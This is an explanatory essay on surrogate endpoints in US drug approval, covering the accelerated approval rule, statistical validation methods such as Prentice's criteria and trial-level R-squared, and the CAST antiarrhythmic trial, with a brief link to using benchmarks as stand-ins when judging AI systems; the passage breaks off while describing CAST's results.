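# Surrogate endpoints in drug approval and what they teach about judging AI systems by benchmarks

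## What is a surrogate endpoint, and when can a drug be approved on one?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a drug trial uses in place of the result patients care about. A company testing a blood pressure pill, for instance, may measure blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes, because earlier research gives good reason to think that lower pressure means fewer strokes. More than half of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drug approvals now rest on surrogates, according to *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024).

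Researchers use surrogate endpoints mostly to save time and money. To show that a drug prolongs life, they have to wait until enough patients have died to tell a real difference between the groups from chance. In *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process* (2005), the biostatistician Thomas Fleming writes that it could take large, long and expensive trials to learn whether a drug extends survival in newly diagnosed breast cancer, or whether a vaccine slows the spread of HIV. A biomarker can change much sooner. When researchers switched AIDS patients from the drug zidovudine (AZT) to a newer one, didanosine (ddI), the patients' count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, had risen by week eight. The FDA approved ddI based on those counts in 1991. The same study proved that switching helped patients a year later, as the AIDS activist Mark Harrington recounts in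 *Access Versus Answers* (1996).

### Outcomes, biomarkers and surrogates

The official US definitions come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016). A clinical outcome describes how a person feels, functions or survives. A biomarker, which by definition is not a clinical outcome, is a characteristic that doctors or researchers measure as a sign of a healthy bodily process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Blood glucose is a biomarker, and so is the amount of amyloid protein on a brain scan.

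A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it as a substitute for a clinical outcome that it is expected to predict. Most biomarkers are never used this way. Doctors use them to diagnose a disease or watch for side effects, and for those purposes a biomarker only needs to track the disease. For a surrogate endpoint, a drug's effect on the biomarker must also predict the drug's effect on the patient.

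Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate that predicts clinical benefit. Many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) reduces the risk of stroke. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains that researchers can therefore test a new drug faster and in fewer people by measuring blood pressure. Tumour shrinkage is a more doubtful surrogate. Patients whose cancer is growing face more symptoms and a higher risk of death, but shrinkage may not last, and Fleming stresses that it does not prove that a patient will feel better or live longer. HIV viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material (RNA) in the blood, was at first a plausible surrogate and later became an accepted one.

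Some early measures are themselves clinical outcomes. Seizure frequency in an epilepsy trial is not a surrogate, because patients experience the seizures directly. Exercise tolerance in heart failure is similar. It can be measured earlier than survival and may predict it, but it also describes how the patient functions now. The working group calls such a measure an intermediate clinical endpoint.

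### Three grades of surrogate

The FDA sorts surrogates by how much evidence supports them. Researchers are still evaluating candidate surrogates, which cannot yet support an approval. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale in biology or population studies, but too little trial data to show that it predicts a clinical benefit. It can support accelerated approval, which requires the company to prove the benefit afterward. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. It can support regular approval, which the FDA calls "traditional", and the company then doesn't have to run another trial to show that patients benefit.

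The FDA publishes a list of the measures it accepts, the *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. The table lists blood pressure, LDL cholesterol and haemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood glucose) as grounds for regular approval in the relevant diseases. It lists a reduction in amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease as grounds for accelerated approval only. Tumour response can support either, depending on the disease, the size and duration of the effect, the remaining uncertainty and what other treatments offer.

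So a measure is graded for a particular use, and its grade can differ between settings. An accepted use can be narrow. For example, the FDA accepts bone density as the main endpoint for treating osteoporosis in men, but only after trials in postmenopausal women have established the drug's effect on spinal fractures. The agency also removes a surrogate from the list if an accelerated approval relied on it and the later trials failed to show the expected benefit.

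The strength of the evidence behind a "validated" surrogate is less clear than the definitions suggest. Fleming, who wants a combined analysis of many randomised trials before a surrogate is called validated, concluded in 2005 that validated surrogates are rare. Yet the FDA's table has more than 200 entries, and many of them support regular approval. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, offers a likely explanation. FDA officials used to say that regular approval on a surrogate usually required at least combined analyses of trials, but more recently they have described weighing a range of sources, including evidence about mechanism. The table does not show how strong the evidence is for any entry, so a reader cannot tell which surrogates are as well supported as blood pressure and which have much less evidence.

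Even blood pressure is an imperfect surrogate. In 1992 the FDA noted that reductions in blood pressure had predicted the effect on stroke better than on coronary artery disease, and that lowering cholesterol had a clearer effect on coronary disease than on survival.

### The AIDS crisis and the 1992 rule

Since 1962, when Congress reacted to the thalidomide disaster, US law has required manufacturers to show that a drug is both safe and effective. By the late 1980s, meeting this requirement took longer than many people with AIDS could expect to live. *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991) describes six months to a year of initial safety tests, up to two years of trials in several hundred patients, one to three more years of trials in thousands, and then an FDA review with a limit of 180 days.

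On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, as documented in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. ACT UP, which organized the protest, wanted the agency to approve drugs sooner, once tests had shown them to be safe and "theoretically effective", in the words of WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). It also wanted to end placebo trials in people with AIDS. The activists said they were "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy".

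Ten days later the FDA published an interim rule, *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988), to speed treatments to desperately ill patients. The protest was too recent to have produced the rule. Levi traces it to pressure from patients' advocates and the drug industry, and to a deregulation task force under Vice President George Bush. Under the new procedure, a company could apply for approval after the middle stage of trials.

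The FDA went further in 1991, when it approved ddI based on a surrogate, the CD4 cell count. The rise in CD4 cells was small, about fifteen per cubic millimetre of blood, but studies of AZT had already given the agency some evidence on how changes in CD4 counts related to patients' health. In 1992 it approved a related drug, zalcitabine (ddC), for use with AZT, again based on CD4 counts.

The FDA then wrote this practice into regulation. It published the final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), on 11 December 1992, and the rule took effect a month later. The rule covers drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses that offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatment. The company must show, in adequate and well-controlled trials, that the drug affects a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. An effect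 on a clinical endpoint other than survival or irreversible harm can also qualify. The company must also study the drug further to verify its benefit. *Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires this trial to be adequate and well-controlled and to be carried out "with due diligence". The FDA expected this confirmatory trial to be under way, in most cases, when it approved the drug. If the trial fails to verify the benefit, or the company does not carry it out diligently, the agency may withdraw the approval after a hearing.

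Under the "reasonably likely" standard, the FDA accepts uncertainty about whether a drug's effect on the surrogate will benefit patients. Trials must still establish in the ordinary way that the drug changes the surrogate.

Critics of the proposal included Paul Leber, who directed the FDA's own neuropharmacology division. He objected that it relied on "the speculations of experts" about unvalidated surrogates, as Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act* reported. The FDA answered that the law doesn't specify particular endpoints and that it had for years approved drugs based on their effects on blood pressure and cholesterol. This answers the legal objection better than the scientific one. As the agency acknowledged, very good evidence had linked those two measures to patients' health, and the new route was meant for surrogates that lacked such evidence.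 The confirmatory trial makes the arrangement scientifically defensible, so it matters a great deal whether companies complete it.

Harrington saw early that once a company's drug is on the market, the company has much less incentive to run a trial that could get the drug withdrawn. The study of ddI, one of the first two drugs, confirmed a modest benefit. For the other, ddC, a later trial found that combining it with AZT worked no better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT. By Harrington's account, ddC's maker, Hoffmann-La Roche, never ran the follow-up studies it had promised.

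HIV treatment later became the best example in favor of accelerated approval. Gould, Campbell and colleagues (2022) report in *A framework for assessing the impact of accelerated approval* that thirty HIV treatments received accelerated approval and all of them met their requirements for later study. That is hard to reconcile with Harrington's charge about ddC, though part of the difference may come from how the drug is classified. Harrington counts ddC as the first accelerated approval, whereas the FDA wrote in December 1992 that it had approved the drug under earlier procedures.

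By the late 1990s, combination therapy had reduced HIV-related illness so much that trials counting deaths or disease progression were no longer feasible for every drug, according to the FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on the subject. Seachrist reported for the trade publication BioWorld that an advisory panel agreed that lasting suppression of viral RNA predicts clinical benefit. The FDA later described viral RNA as a validated surrogate and advised companies to seek regular approval from the start, according to BioCentury's *FDA HIV draft recommends seeking full approval*.

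Accelerated approval was used mainly for infectious diseases at first, and they accounted for 65 percent of the approvals in its first ten years. From 2012 to 2021, 83 percent were for cancer, as *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* shows.

### Surrogates outside the accelerated route

Only one of the three best-known surrogate failures involved accelerated approval, although that route tends to get the blame because it openly tolerates weak surrogates. The FDA gave aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, accelerated approval in 2021 because it cleared amyloid. The other two cases involved regular approval. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, was approved because it lowered blood glucose. Encainide and flecainide, which suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths, were approved before the accelerated route existed. When the FDA wrote the 1992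 rule creating that route, its leading example of a misleading surrogate was the trial that showed the increase in deaths.

In 1992 some commenters feared that surrogates would become the normal way to bring drugs to market. The FDA called the fear "groundless", arguing that most drugs treat conditions such as pain or acute infection, where doctors can readily measure the response. McIntyre cites a review in which surrogates supported 48 percent of approvals in 1995–1997 and 60 percent in 2015–2017. The FDA's own figure for new drugs in 2010–2012 is 45 percent. The counts are not fully consistent, but surrogates are routine in all of them, and many of these approvals were regular rather than accelerated.

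In one respect, a poor surrogate is more dangerous in regular approval than in accelerated approval. Accelerated approval requires the company to find out whether patients benefit, but that requirement no longer applies once the FDA accepts a surrogate as validated. If the FDA was wrong to accept it, the error may go unnoticed until someone runs an outcome trial for another reason.

People who work on AI safety cite this history because decisions to release AI systems also rest partly on stand-in measures. An AI evaluation is any structured test of a system's abilities or behaviour. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks, on which developers or outside testers score AI systems. Developers run these tests before release, when nobody can yet observe what the public will do with the system, so they have to use, for example, a score for refusing dangerous requests in place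 of a measure of actual harm.

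## What would show that a surrogate can replace the outcome?

A marker can predict quite accurately which patients will die without showing whether a drug prevents death. The prediction comes from comparing patients, since those with worse readings die sooner, but a drug may change a patient's reading without affecting the cause of death.

Fleming writes that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." His example is HIV in pregnancy. Women with more advanced infection have more virus in their blood. The virus lowers their CD4 counts and makes them more likely to infect their babies, so a low CD4 count strongly predicts transmission. A doctor could raise the mother's count before delivery with interleukin-2, a protein that stimulates the immune system. Fleming would not expect this to protect the child, because the mother would still have as much virus. He has similar doubts about PSA, a protein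 that rises as prostate cancer grows but does not make the patient ill.

Predicting the outcome more accurately is not enough to let a surrogate replace it. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models that estimate the risk of heart failure from an electrocardiogram. Such a model can measure a treatment's benefit only if the treatment works through a mechanism that shows up on the electrocardiogram. This requirement is much stronger than a close association between the model's estimate and heart failure, and testing it requires outcomes from treated patients.

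### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

In Fleming's example, the disease affects both the CD4 count and the baby's risk, but the count does not cause the transmission, so it is off the causal path. Fleming and the biostatistician David DeMets described this failure and three others in a 1996 article that later statisticians often cite.

A disease may have several paths to the outcome, and a treatment may block only the path that runs through the surrogate. Surgical patients who carry the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in the nose have a higher risk of infected wounds. In a trial of 4,000 patients that Fleming describes, 4.6 percent of those who received the nasal antibiotic mupirocin still carried the bacterium in the nose after surgery, compared with 21.3 percent of those on placebo. Yet the rates of *S. aureus* infection at the surgical site were almost the same, 2.3 percent with mupirocin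 and 2.4 percent with placebo. Fleming suggests that the bacteria may have survived on the skin or in the gut, or returned to the nose.

A treatment may also work in a way that the surrogate does not measure, so a useful treatment can look useless. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives the example of smoking. Researchers comparing education programmes to prevent lung cancer could reasonably measure how much people smoke. That measure would not help them compare preventive drugs, since a drug could prevent lung cancer without anyone smoking less.

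Finally, a treatment may affect the patient in ways unrelated to the disease process, as encainide and flecainide did. Researchers do not intend these effects, so they often fail to anticipate or record them. Fleming also cites a trial of the antibiotic clarithromycin in AIDS patients with a bacterial infection of the blood. Higher doses reduced the amount of bacteria by 80 percent compared with the lowest dose, so anyone judging by bacterial counts would have preferred them. But 5.7 percent of patients died within twelve weeks on 500 mg twice a day, compared with 25.5 percent on 1,000 mg and 28.0 percent on 2,000 mg.

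### The surrogate paradox

The clarithromycin result comes close to what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. The simple example below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

Suppose that 10 percent of patients with a certain marker die within a year, and 4 percent of patients without it. Half of untreated patients have the marker, so 7 percent of untreated patients die. A new drug reduces the share of patients with the marker from 50 percent to 10 percent. If the drug affected deaths only through the marker, the death rate would fall to 4.6 percent, because a tenth of patients would face the 10 percent risk and the rest would face the 4 percent risk. But the drug is also toxic in a way unrelated to the marker, which adds 4 percentage points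 to every patient's risk and brings the actual death rate to 8.6 percent.

| | Untreated | Treated, as predicted | Treated, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths among patients with the marker | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Deaths among patients without the marker | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Deaths among all patients | 7% | 4.6% | 8.6% |

Among treated patients, those with the marker still die more often than those without it, so checking whether the marker predicts death would not reveal the drug's harm. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect needs about 20 patients in each group to show that the drug reduces the marker, but about 4,400 in each group to show that it raises deaths from 7 to 8.6 percent. A company that runs only the small trial will see a large, convincing reduction in the marker and will probably miss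 the increase in deaths.

The result depends on how toxic the drug is. If it added less than 2.4 points of risk, it would still save lives, though fewer than the marker predicts. This error is milder than mistaking a harmful drug for a helpful one, but it is even harder to notice.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice proposed a definition strict enough to exclude such cases. A measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Let $Z$ stand for the treatment a patient receives, $S$ for the surrogate, $T$ for the true outcome and $f$ for a probability distribution. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write the definition as

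$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

The left side means that the surrogate has the same distribution whichever treatment patients receive, and the right side means the same for the outcome. So the treatment has no effect on the surrogate if and only if it has no effect on the outcome.

Researchers would need a large number of trials to check this directly. Statisticians therefore use four conditions that they can examine in the data from one trial:

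- $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$: the treatment changes the surrogate.
- $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$: the treatment changes the outcome.
- $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$: the surrogate predicts the outcome.
- $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$: once the surrogate is known, the outcome is independent of the treatment.

The independence condition matters most. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient took should not change the forecast. The invented drug changes both the marker and the death rate, and the marker remains predictive. But the drug fails the independence condition because a patient with the marker has a 10 percent risk of death without the drug and a 14 percent risk with it.

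Prentice shows how demanding this is with breast cancer screening, where researchers might hope to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. For that to work, screened and unscreened women without such a diagnosis must have the same risk of dying of breast cancer, so "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis must also have the same risk, so the category has to be narrow enough that screening no longer makes a difference to anyone in it. Widening the category to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

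It is also hard to confirm that a surrogate meets the independence condition, because this means proving that a difference is absent. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, work through a trial in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The drug, interferon-α, roughly doubled the odds of serious vision loss at one year (odds ratio 1.93). After they adjusted for the surrogate, vision loss at six months, the odds ratio fell to 1.44 and was no longer statistically significant. A good surrogate would produce this result, but so would a poor one in a trial too small to detect the remaining effect.

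The conditions are also somewhat circular. They require a treatment that clearly changes the outcome, and a researcher who has already shown that has less need of a surrogate. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that randomisation makes the treatment groups comparable, but does not randomise which patients end up with good surrogate values. Those patients may have been healthier from the start, in which case their initial health would explain part of the link between surrogate and outcome.

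Researchers also never see the same patient both with and without the drug, so they cannot observe whether the patients whose markers improve are the ones who benefit. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, therefore score a surrogate by the least it could explain under any pattern that they regard as plausible and that fits the data. The score shrinks towards zero when the data cannot rule out harm. A surrogate that works well may therefore still score poorly.

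Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that would qualify. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large American study of heart disease prevention. Men in the intervention group had better blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from coronary disease did not appear. He thought lowering a risk factor might take years to bring its full benefit and might never make up for the earlier damage. If so, two people with the same cholesterol level could have different risks, depending on what their levels had been before.

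### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, looked for something more informative than a test that a surrogate passes or fails. They estimated how much of a treatment's effect on the outcome goes through the surrogate:

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion explained is 1 if no effect remains and 0 if adjusting makes no difference.

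They applied this to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. In the data they analysed, 6.9 percent of the men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, against 8.8 percent on placebo. The estimated effect was −0.261 on the scale of their statistical model, and −0.131 after they adjusted for cholesterol one year into the trial, so the fall in cholesterol appeared to explain half the benefit. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that share ran from 7 percent to 591 percent, so the fall in cholesterol could have explained very little of the benefit or all of it.

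Such a wide interval is typical, because the formula divides by the treatment effect, and most trials measure that effect imprecisely. In the cholestyramine trial, the effect was just over twice its standard error, enough to count as statistically significant. Freedman and colleagues calculated that, with an effect of that size, even a surrogate that explained the whole effect would have only about a 39 percent chance of being shown to explain at least half of it. The chance rises to 92 percent if the effect is four times its standard error, but few trials produce such clear effects. Buyse and Molenberghs add that when researchers know the effect on the outcome that precisely, they no longer need the surrogate.

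A more basic flaw is that the measure is not really a proportion, since it can fall below 0 or above 100 percent. Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with the time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival, and got 134 percent. The invented drug with the toxic side effect raises deaths by 1.6 points overall and by 4 points after adjustment, so its "proportion" is minus 150 percent. A negative number at least shows that something is wrong, but calculating it requires an outcome trial.

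### Comparing many trials

One trial yields one effect on the surrogate and one effect on the outcome. Researchers can divide one by the other, but they cannot tell whether the ratio would hold for other patients or another drug. Buyse and colleagues therefore used data from many trials, or from many hospitals within a trial, and measured two relationships separately.

Individual-level association means that patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. Statisticians measure it as the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients, after removing differences due to trial and treatment. Trial-level surrogacy means that the size of a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts the size of its effect on the outcome. Here each trial counts as one observation.

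Trial-level surrogacy is easiest to picture as a graph with one dot for each trial. The further right a dot lies, the more the treatment improved the surrogate, and the higher it lies, the more the treatment improved the outcome. If the dots fall close to a sloping straight line, a researcher with a new trial can find its surrogate effect on the horizontal axis, go up to the line and read off the likely effect on the outcome. If they form a shapeless cloud, the surrogate effect is no guide. The trial-level R-squared measures how closely the dots follow the line, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect fit. In its simplest form it is

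$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\, d_{bb}}$$

where $d_{aa}$ is the variance across trials of the effects on the surrogate, $d_{bb}$ the variance of the effects on the outcome, and $d_{ab}$ the covariance between them.

A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes well but treatment effects across trials badly. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper on testing AI products, proves that Prentice's conditions can hold exactly within every trial while the effects on the surrogate give no information about the effects on the outcome. This could happen if a higher value of the surrogate protected patients in some trials and harmed them in others. He also proves that the effects on the surrogate and the outcome can match perfectly from trial to trial even when Prentice's conditions fail in each one. A regulator deciding on a new drug needs the trial-level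 relationship, because the decision concerns the treatment's effect rather than a patient's prospects.

In ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues found a trial-level R-squared of 0.94 and an individual-level figure of 0.89. They concluded that time to progression could replace survival, though the time saved would be modest because most patients died within a year of progression. In macular degeneration the figures were only 0.69 and 0.48, too low for a reliable surrogate, even though the surrogate and the outcome were scores on the same kind of eye chart, taken at six months and one year. In *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the data by asking only whether each patient's sight had improved or worsened, and found a trial-level figure of just 0.38.

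A high R-squared can also be misleading. The ovarian data came from only four trials, so the statisticians divided the two larger ones by hospital, which gave them 50 groups, some with as few as two patients. Burzykowski, in *Meta-analysis and validation of surrogate endpoints*, calls validation by hospital problematic. The same patients are used to estimate the treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the outcome, so chance errors in the two estimates tend to be correlated. In small groups, these errors can produce a high R-squared that mostly reflects the association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients.

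A single unusual trial can have a similar influence. Burzykowski reports an R-squared of 0.93, or 0.98 after correcting for estimation error, for ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer with a total of 3,089 patients. The surrogate was how long patients lived without their cancer progressing. But one trial, with 148 patients, showed a far larger effect than any other on both the surrogate and survival. Without it, the uncorrected R-squared falls to about 0.55. Part of the drop is expected, because the other nine trials had fairly similar results and noise obscures small differences. Still, the evidence for a linear relationship across the whole range depends heavily on one small trial.

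### How large an effect on the surrogate is enough?

Molenberghs and colleagues set no R-squared threshold for accepting a surrogate, and regard the decision as partly a matter of clinical judgement. A company also cannot tell from R-squared whether its drug has improved the surrogate enough to expect a real benefit. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) proposed a measure to answer that question in *Surrogate threshold effect*.

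The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict, with stated confidence, an effect on the outcome greater than zero. To find it, they return to the graph of trials and draw a band around the line, wide enough to contain the true outcome effect of a new trial with, say, 95 percent probability. At small surrogate effects, the lower edge of the band lies below zero, so the treatment might do nothing or even cause harm. Further right, the lower edge rises and crosses the zero line. The surrogate effect at the crossing point is the threshold. In symbols, it is the value $\alpha_0$ for which

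$$\hat\beta(\alpha_0) - 1.96\sqrt{V(\alpha_0)} = 0$$

where $\hat\beta(\alpha_0)$ is the predicted effect on the outcome and $V(\alpha_0)$ is the variance of the prediction.

In another invented example, each unit of improvement in a marker goes with 0.2 percentage points fewer deaths, and the band extends 2 points on either side of the line. (A real band usually widens towards the ends.) The threshold is 10 units, where the predicted benefit is 2 points. A drug that improves the marker by 6 units has a predicted benefit of 1.2 points, but the true effect could lie anywhere between 3.2 points fewer deaths and 0.8 points more. Even if the improvement in the marker were statistically beyond doubt, it would not be enough to show that the drug reduces deaths.

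The band is wide if the dots scatter around the line or if there are too few trials to fix the line's position. R-squared reflects only the scatter, so, as Molenberghs and colleagues explain, a surrogate with an R-squared close to 1 can still have a threshold so high that the surrogate is of doubtful use. They recommend checking that the threshold lies well within the range of effects that earlier treatments achieved. If no drug has reached it, the surrogate cannot be used to predict benefit for any realistic drug.

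### Validation does not extend to every new drug

All of these statistics describe treatments that researchers have already tested. Fleming discusses an analysis by Daniel Sargent of fifteen trials in patients who had surgery for stage 3 colon cancer. Across eighteen comparisons, the effect on survival without recurrence during the first three years closely tracked the effect on overall survival at five years. Every experimental treatment was based on the same drug, 5-fluorouracil. Fleming accepts this as good evidence for drugs that work in a similar way, but thinks it would be an overstatement to say the trials validated the surrogate beyond that disease setting and class of treatments.

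He shows what can go wrong with an example from HIV prevention. Short courses of antiretroviral drugs reduce the transmission of HIV from mother to child, and that reduction probably predicts fewer illnesses and deaths among infants. Feeding babies formula instead of breast milk also reduces transmission. But in places without clean water, formula can expose infants to serious bacterial infections, so the same reduction in transmission could greatly overstate the benefit. Researchers therefore ran a randomised trial of formula against breastfeeding that counted illness and deaths as well as HIV infections.

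Liu and colleagues warn that a surrogate that works in one study may perform differently in a population with different baseline characteristics. A surrogate validated for one outcome may also be weaker for another. Blood pressure, for example, is a weaker surrogate for coronary disease than for stroke.

Statisticians can make a validation apply more broadly by including trials of more kinds of treatment. Buyse and colleagues argue that differences between trials help, because if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays constant across varied patients and drugs, there is more reason to trust it in the next case. But they call applying it to a new treatment a "leap of faith" that rests mainly on biology. When a drug is the first with its mechanism, researchers have no earlier trials of similar drugs to analyze. They have to argue from what they know about the disease and the drug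 that no important effect bypasses the surrogate, and such an argument is likely to miss unexpected toxicity. Fleming concludes that it is easier to show directly that a treatment helps patients than to validate a surrogate for it.

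## Why did drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increase deaths?

In the 1980s many American cardiologists used extra heartbeats as a surrogate for sudden death, though nobody had validated it. These beats start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and some people have them after a heart attack. Patients may not feel them, but doctors can count them with a portable recorder. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that frequent extra beats were associated with a fourfold higher death rate. Several drugs suppressed the beats very effectively. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), doctors concluded that the drugs should therefore prevent sudden deaths.

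A 1983 review of trials had already found no evidence that these drugs reduced death rates, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*. But most of the trials were small, did not select patients with frequent extra beats, and may have used the wrong drugs or doses, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. People who believed in the treatment could therefore attribute the results to flaws in the trials. Beta blockers were the exception and did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but the cardiologist James Maloney noted in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) that this benefit seemed unrelated to suppressing extra beats.

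### What the FDA approved and what doctors prescribed

Flecainide (sold by 3M Riker as Tambocor) came to market in 1986, and encainide (sold by Bristol-Myers as Enkaid) in 1987. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias. It had also approved them for less severe ventricular arrhythmias that caused symptoms, if the doctor thought the benefit outweighed the known risk of making the rhythm worse. Treating people who had extra beats but no symptoms was therefore off-label.

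Many doctors did so anyway. In a survey of US cardiologists taken before the trial's results, about half of respondents gave antiarrhythmic drugs of some kind to patients with few or no symptoms after a heart attack. Maloney adds that encainide and flecainide had become extremely popular for rapid rhythms that start in the heart's upper chambers, another use the FDA had not approved. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989, for approved and unapproved uses combined.

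Promotion encouraged wide use of these drugs. The Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, reported on FDA documents that a congressional subcommittee released in 1991. An FDA medical officer had called Bristol-Myers's launch brochure for encainide "totally unbalanced and unacceptable", but the company went ahead with much the same campaign. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, testified that the agency found it hard to object because the company was overemphasising use for mild arrhythmia, which "was, in fact, an approved indication."

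*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an argument by the philosopher Holman, who sees the episode as a case of massive commercial bias and doubts that it discredits reasoning from mechanisms. The brochure supports the claim of commercial bias, but the belief that suppressing irregular heartbeats would save lives extended well beyond the companies. DeMets and Friedman describe it as the consensus, and it shaped even the publicly funded trial that refuted it.

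### How the trial worked

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, first ran a pilot study in 500 patients. The pilot confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and found no major toxicity, but it was too small to measure an effect on deaths. The institute then planned the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), with 4,400 patients. Many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical because it would deny half the patients drugs that they believed obviously worked.

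The investigators were confident too, and planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for benefit. Before enrolment began, the independent safety board asked for stronger proof of benefit and added a boundary for harm, although its members did not expect to need it.

The trial began in June 1987 and went as follows:

1. Clinics enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra beats an hour, few or no symptoms, and a weakened heart.
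2. In a run-in phase, every patient took one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine), in random order and without a placebo group. The investigators were looking for a drug that suppressed at least 80 percent of that patient's extra beats.
3. Patients left the trial if no drug achieved this, if their arrhythmia got worse or if they could not tolerate the drugs.
4. The investigators randomised the remaining patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.
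5. They then counted deaths from arrhythmia, and deaths from any cause as a secondary measure.

By 30 March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised 1,727 of them, including 1,455 in the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

Because of the run-in, the surrogate had already improved in every patient who was randomised. This made the trial a favourable test of the theory, since failure to suppress the beats could not explain a disappointing result. The run-in also removed people who reacted badly in the first days, so the comparison with placebo could not measure the danger of starting treatment.

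The selection also helps to explain why so few patients on placebo died. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that the placebo group's rate of arrhythmic death was as low as in earlier trials of heart attack survivors with no ventricular arrhythmia. Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991), in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, followed 318 patients who survived the run-in but were not randomised. Of these patients, who were sicker at the start, 8.5 percent died or needed resuscitation, compared with 4 percent of the placebo group. The low death rate on placebo limits how far the results apply to sicker patients, but it does not explain why the drug group did so much worse, because randomisation divided the same selected patients between drug and placebo.

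### The deaths

The safety board first saw results in September 1988, with the two groups labeled "Drug X" and "Drug Y". There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. The board thought 22 deaths were too few to act on, and chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs. Clinics had been slow to report, and with the late reports included, the count at that date was 10 in the first group and 22 in the second, which would not have crossed the boundary for harm.

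The results soon became more extreme. In April 1989 the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when the trial had recorded only about 15 percent of the planned events. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, over an average follow-up of ten months. Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5.

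The final analysis, published in 1991, gives 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. It covers 43 more patients, presumably people randomised in the last weeks before the board acted, and it includes data that were still outstanding in 1989. DeMets and Friedman reproduce the causes:

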